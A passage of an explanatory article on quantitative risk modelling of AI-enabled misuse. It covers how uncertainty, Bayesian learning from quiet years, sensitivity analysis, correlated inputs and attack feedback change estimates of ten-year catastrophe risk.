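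Suppose two actors have yearly attack probabilities that average 10%. If each has 10%, the chance of ten years without an attack is 0.9^20, or 12.2%. If one has 20% and the other 0, the chance is 0.8^10, or 10.7%, which is slightly lower, as Sotos says. Now suppose both have the same probability, which is equally likely to be 0 or 20%. The chance of ten years without an attack is 100% if that probability is 0 and 0.8^20, or 1.2%, if it is 20%, so the average is 50.6%.

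For the tiny probabilities in Sotos's model, known differences between people hardly matter. With 180,000 people and a P of one in ten million, the median survival time was about 39 years. If half the people had a tenth of that probability and the other half had 1.9 times as much, the median would still be about 39 years. If everyone instead had the same probability, equally likely to be either of those two values, the median would rise to about 65 years.

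Sotos supports his remark with an extreme case, in which one person learns the technology in order to end civilization and so has a P of 1. Survival then falls to zero. But one such person among 180,000 would also raise the average P to at least 1 in 180,000, more than fifty times the one in ten million assumed above. Most of the fall in survival comes from this higher average rather than from the wider spread.

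Uncertainty about the yearly attack rate lowers the estimated cumulative risk only relative to using a known rate equal to the mean. In Righetti's case, replacing the median with the full range doubles the estimated ten-year risk, because the mean of that range is three times the median.

### Learning from quiet years

Someone who is unsure of the rate should lower their estimate of it as years pass without an attack. Suppose that the capability has spread fully, no defence exists and ten years pass with no attack. The chance of ten such years is 98.5% at a rate of 0.15% a year, 90.5% at 1% and 27.3% at 13%. Bayes' rule multiplies each rate's weight by the matching chance and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The weight on the 13% rate falls from 18.5% to 6.3%, and the expected rate falls from 3.1% to 1.6% a year. The risk over the next ten years is then 11.7% instead of 19.7%.

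*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) uses this mechanism to explain why things that have lasted a long time often go on to last longer still. Survival is evidence against the high rates, so the rate an observer should expect keeps falling even though the true rate stays constant.

If a calculation treats the rate as known, new observations cannot change that rate. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* compares this to being certain that a coin is fair, in which case even a million heads in a row would not change the forecast for the next toss.

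How much to learn from quiet years depends on the starting weights. Ord discusses a rule from the French mathematician Laplace, which gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that a run of n successes ends on the next trial. After ten quiet years, the rule gives an 8.3% chance of an attack in the next year, about five times the 1.6% above. Laplace assumed that every probability from 0 to 100% was equally likely at the start, which would mean a 50% chance of an attack in the first year. That assumption suits a coin or an urn about which nothing is known, but it leaves out what Righetti and the forecasters know about rare attacks.

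An analyst also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Righetti used the record of past plots to choose his attempt rates, so the absence of a bioterrorist epidemic before 2025 already affects his range, and only later years are new evidence.

Quiet years before the capability spreads are weak evidence about the rate afterwards. When access is zero, the added hazard contributes nothing to the hazard rate, so a quiet decade is equally likely whether the added hazard is high or low, and the weights don't change. Suppose, as a simplification, that the three rates describe full access and that access averaged 5% over ten quiet years. The 13% rate would have meant 0.65% a year, and the expected rate at full access falls only from 3.1% to 3.0%.

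Ord shows that a long quiet period still suggests a longer future if the hazard grows as a power of time, such as its square, and its overall size is sufficiently uncertain. If the hazard grows exponentially, a quiet period no longer suggests this. The early part of a logistic access curve is close to exponential, so a quiet record gives little reassurance while a capability is starting to spread.

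The attack rate in earlier years is some evidence about motives, since widespread reluctance to commit mass murder would keep both the baseline and the added hazard low. But AI would mostly extend the capability to people without biology doctorates. They have had little reason to try something at which they would almost certainly fail, so their past restraint is weak evidence of what they would do with a better chance of success.

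Evidence will also be slow to accumulate once access is complete. Three quiet years without a defence would lower the expected rate only from 3.1% to 2.5%. In the running example, the defence arrives after those three years, so any later quiet years could reflect the defence rather than a low added hazard.

### Which inputs move the result

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how far the result moves. For this analysis, suppose that attackers in the running example gain the capability after one year and that the defence arrives three years later, in year 4. The ten-year window then contains one year before access, three undefended years and six defended ones. The baseline adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard and the capability adds 1.2% × (3 + 0.1 × 6), or 0.0432, which gives a total risk of 7.1%.

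| Input | Values tried | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Added hazard | 0.4% to 12% a year | 4.3% to 37.0% |
| Baseline hazard | 0.005% to 1% a year | 4.3% to 13.3% |
| Time window | 5 to 25 years | 5.1% to 12.7% |
| Defence lag | 1 to 6 years | 5.0% to 10.0% |
| Defence effectiveness | 99% to 50% | 6.5% to 9.7% |
| Date of access, with the defence always in year 4 | Year 3 to year 0.5 | 4.8% to 7.6% |
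| Date of access, with the defence always three years later | Year 3 to year 0.5 | 6.8% to 7.1% |

The added hazard matters most, mainly because its range is so wide. Its low value is a little above the 0.32 points implied by the superforecasters' answers about the virology test, and its high value is close to Righetti's 95th percentile. The inputs differ much less in their effects when each changes by the same proportion. A 10% increase in the added hazard raises the cumulative hazard by about 6%, and a 10% increase in the defence lag raises it by about 4%. How much an input appears to matter therefore depends partly on the range it is given, and an analyst who gives the attempt rate an unrealistically narrow range will conclude that it hardly matters.

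The baseline has the second-largest effect on the result, although it usually gets little attention in arguments about AI misuse. Its range here is the middle half of forecasters' answers in the survey about the Active Site trial. A higher baseline raises the total risk without making AI any more dangerous, so a reader who wants only the risk that AI adds needs to subtract the baseline.

The table includes the time window for comparison, but the analyst chooses its length. Further research can't reveal whether 5 or 25 years is the true window, so it makes no sense to average over them.

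The two rows for the date of access differ because later access doesn't lower the risk much unless the defence still arrives on its original date. The two versions of the two-year delay described earlier differ for the same reason.

Changing one input at a time also hides how the effect of each input depends on the others. With an added hazard of 0.4% a year, lengthening the lag from one year to six raises the risk from 3.7% to 5.4%. With an added hazard of 12%, the same change raises it from 21.8% to 54.4%, so fast defence reduces the risk far more if the high estimates are right.

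Uncertainty in the added hazard also raises the central estimate. If the added hazard's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 0.4%, 1.2% and 12%, the weights used earlier give an average ten-year risk of 12.1%, compared with 7.1% from the median alone.

### Inputs that move together

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They write that most current models assume their inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

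Assuming that the chances of success at each step vary independently can make a multi-step attack look harder than it is. Suppose an attack has two steps, and with AI help each has either a 20% or an 80% chance of success, with both values equally likely, depending on how good the AI turns out to be. The average chance of completing both steps is 25% if the two chances vary independently, but 34% if they are always high together or low together.

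Dependence between factors also widens the final range. Assuming lognormal distributions, if three independent factors each have a tenfold 90% range, their product has a 90% range of about 54-fold. If the factors always rise and fall together, the range is 1,000-fold.

Attack and defence can also depend on the same AI progress. Suppose the added hazard in the running example is equally likely to be 0.6% or 2.4% a year, and the defence lag is equally likely to be one year or six. The ten-year risk depends on how the two inputs are correlated.

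| Relationship between the inputs | Possible ten-year risks | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.0%, 6.6%, 7.1% or 16.6% | 8.5% |
| High hazard comes with a short lag | 6.6% or 7.1% | 6.8% |
| High hazard comes with a long lag | 4.0% or 16.6% | 10.3% |

In the second row, rapid progress helps both attackers and defenders, and the two effects almost cancel. The analyst can then be fairly confident about the risk without knowing how fast AI will advance. In the third row, rapid progress overwhelms the defenders, and the same uncertainty about the speed of AI progress leads to a fourfold difference in risk.

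Cybersecurity seems likely to fit partly in the second row and partly in the third. AI can write both patches and exploits, which favours the second row, but the backlog of unrepaired flaws in 2026 favours the third. For DNA screening, the third row looks more realistic because screening rules depend on a vote in Congress, which a better AI model does little to speed up.

Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of possible relationships between inputs grows quickly. A model with five inputs has ten pairs, and one with ten inputs has 45. Estimating a separate correlation for every pair would add more guesses than the data could support. They regard this as a strong argument for keeping models small. A practical compromise is for each simulation run to draw the pace of AI progress first, and then draw the access date, the added hazard and the defence lag to fit that pace. The experts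 then need to judge only how each of these inputs depends on the pace of progress.

### When one attack changes the next

The formulas for cumulative hazard let the rate change over time, but they assume that earlier attacks do not affect it. After an attack, other people might copy it, or governments might crack down and make further attacks harder. Righetti notes that studies have found signs of imitation after media reports of suicides and public shootings. But Covid-19 did not seem to increase ISIS's or al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons, even though it showed how much damage a virus could do.

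What happens after the first attack does not affect the probability of at least one attack. At a constant 1.5% a year, the ten-year risk is 13.9% and the expected number of attacks is 0.150. If the first attack made the rate ten times higher for the rest of the decade, the risk would still be 13.9%, but the expected number would rise to 0.246. If it instead led to a crackdown that prevented all further attacks, the expected number would fall to 0.139, again with no change in the risk. An analyst therefore needs to model the aftermath to report expected deaths, but can often leave it out when reporting only the chance of at least one attack.

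Leaving out the effect of one attack on the rate of later ones is a mistake when a smaller attack comes first. The running example counts only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so a failed or less deadly attack could inspire imitators without being counted. Suppose such smaller attacks occur at a rate of 5% a year, and the first one triples the rate of large attacks from 1.5% to 4.5% a year. The ten-year risk of a large attack then rises from 13.9% to 18.9%. If the first small attack instead leads to a crackdown that halves the rate of large attacks, the risk falls to 12.5%.

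Clusters also distort rates taken from historical records. Suppose past attacks averaged 0.15 per decade but came in groups of three because each initial attack inspired two more. Groups then start at a rate of 0.05 per decade, so the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 4.9%, not the 13.9% calculated by treating every attack as independent.

Few current models include any of this. Jackson and colleagues describe most of them as snapshots, in which an attacker follows a likely path against defenders who do not respond. Bayesian networks, which link uncertain causes and effects in a diagram, handle dependence between inputs well, but standard ones cannot contain feedback loops. Modellers can add separate variables for each period, so that an attack in one year affects defences in the next, but each period adds more quantities to estimate. They can also simulate individual attackers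 and defenders, or keep a simple model and revise it often. Workshop participants worried that the field has too few resources to keep up with new risks with any of these methods.

### Using several models and keeping them current

Workshop participants moved towards agreement that the field needs several models rather than one. The estimate deserves more confidence if models with different structures give similar results, and if they don't, comparing them can reveal which assumption is responsible. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, a method called Bayesian model averaging, and Jackson and colleagues suggest something similar for AI risk. But the catastrophes in question have not happened, so no model has a record of predicting them, and the weights would be expert guesses.

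Models that give different estimates of a risk may still support the same decision. In the sensitivity analysis, bringing the defence forward by one year removes 0.9 years' worth of undefended hazard, while raising its effectiveness from 90% to 95% removes 0.3. The earlier defence is three times as valuable whether the added hazard is 0.4% or 12% a year. Other comparisons depend on the size of the added hazard. A measure that lowered the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2% a year would be better than the earlier defence only if the added hazard were below about 1.1% a year.

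Participants also thought that many current results may in effect be lower bounds, because each model covers only a few scenarios. Lower bounds can help rank safeguards, but they are much less suitable for showing that a risk stays below an acceptable limit. Averaging several models that omit the same scenarios does not fix this problem.

Sensitivity analysis partly checks a model's quality by showing how much the result changes when an input varies over its whole plausible range. If the change is small, an error in that input matters little, but if it is large, better evidence about the input would help. Jackson and colleagues stress that passing such checks does not make a model accurate. They suggest testing parts of it instead, for example by comparing the uplift it assumes with the result of a controlled trial.

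They also recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and the level of confidence in it, so that analysts can tell which assumptions new information affects. Participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but most thought that important new evidence should trigger a revision, in addition to any scheduled updates. Such evidence could be a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption. For example, if a screening law were delayed by two years, the defence lag in the sensitivity analysis would grow from three years to five, and the ten-year risk would rise from 7.1% to 9.0%.
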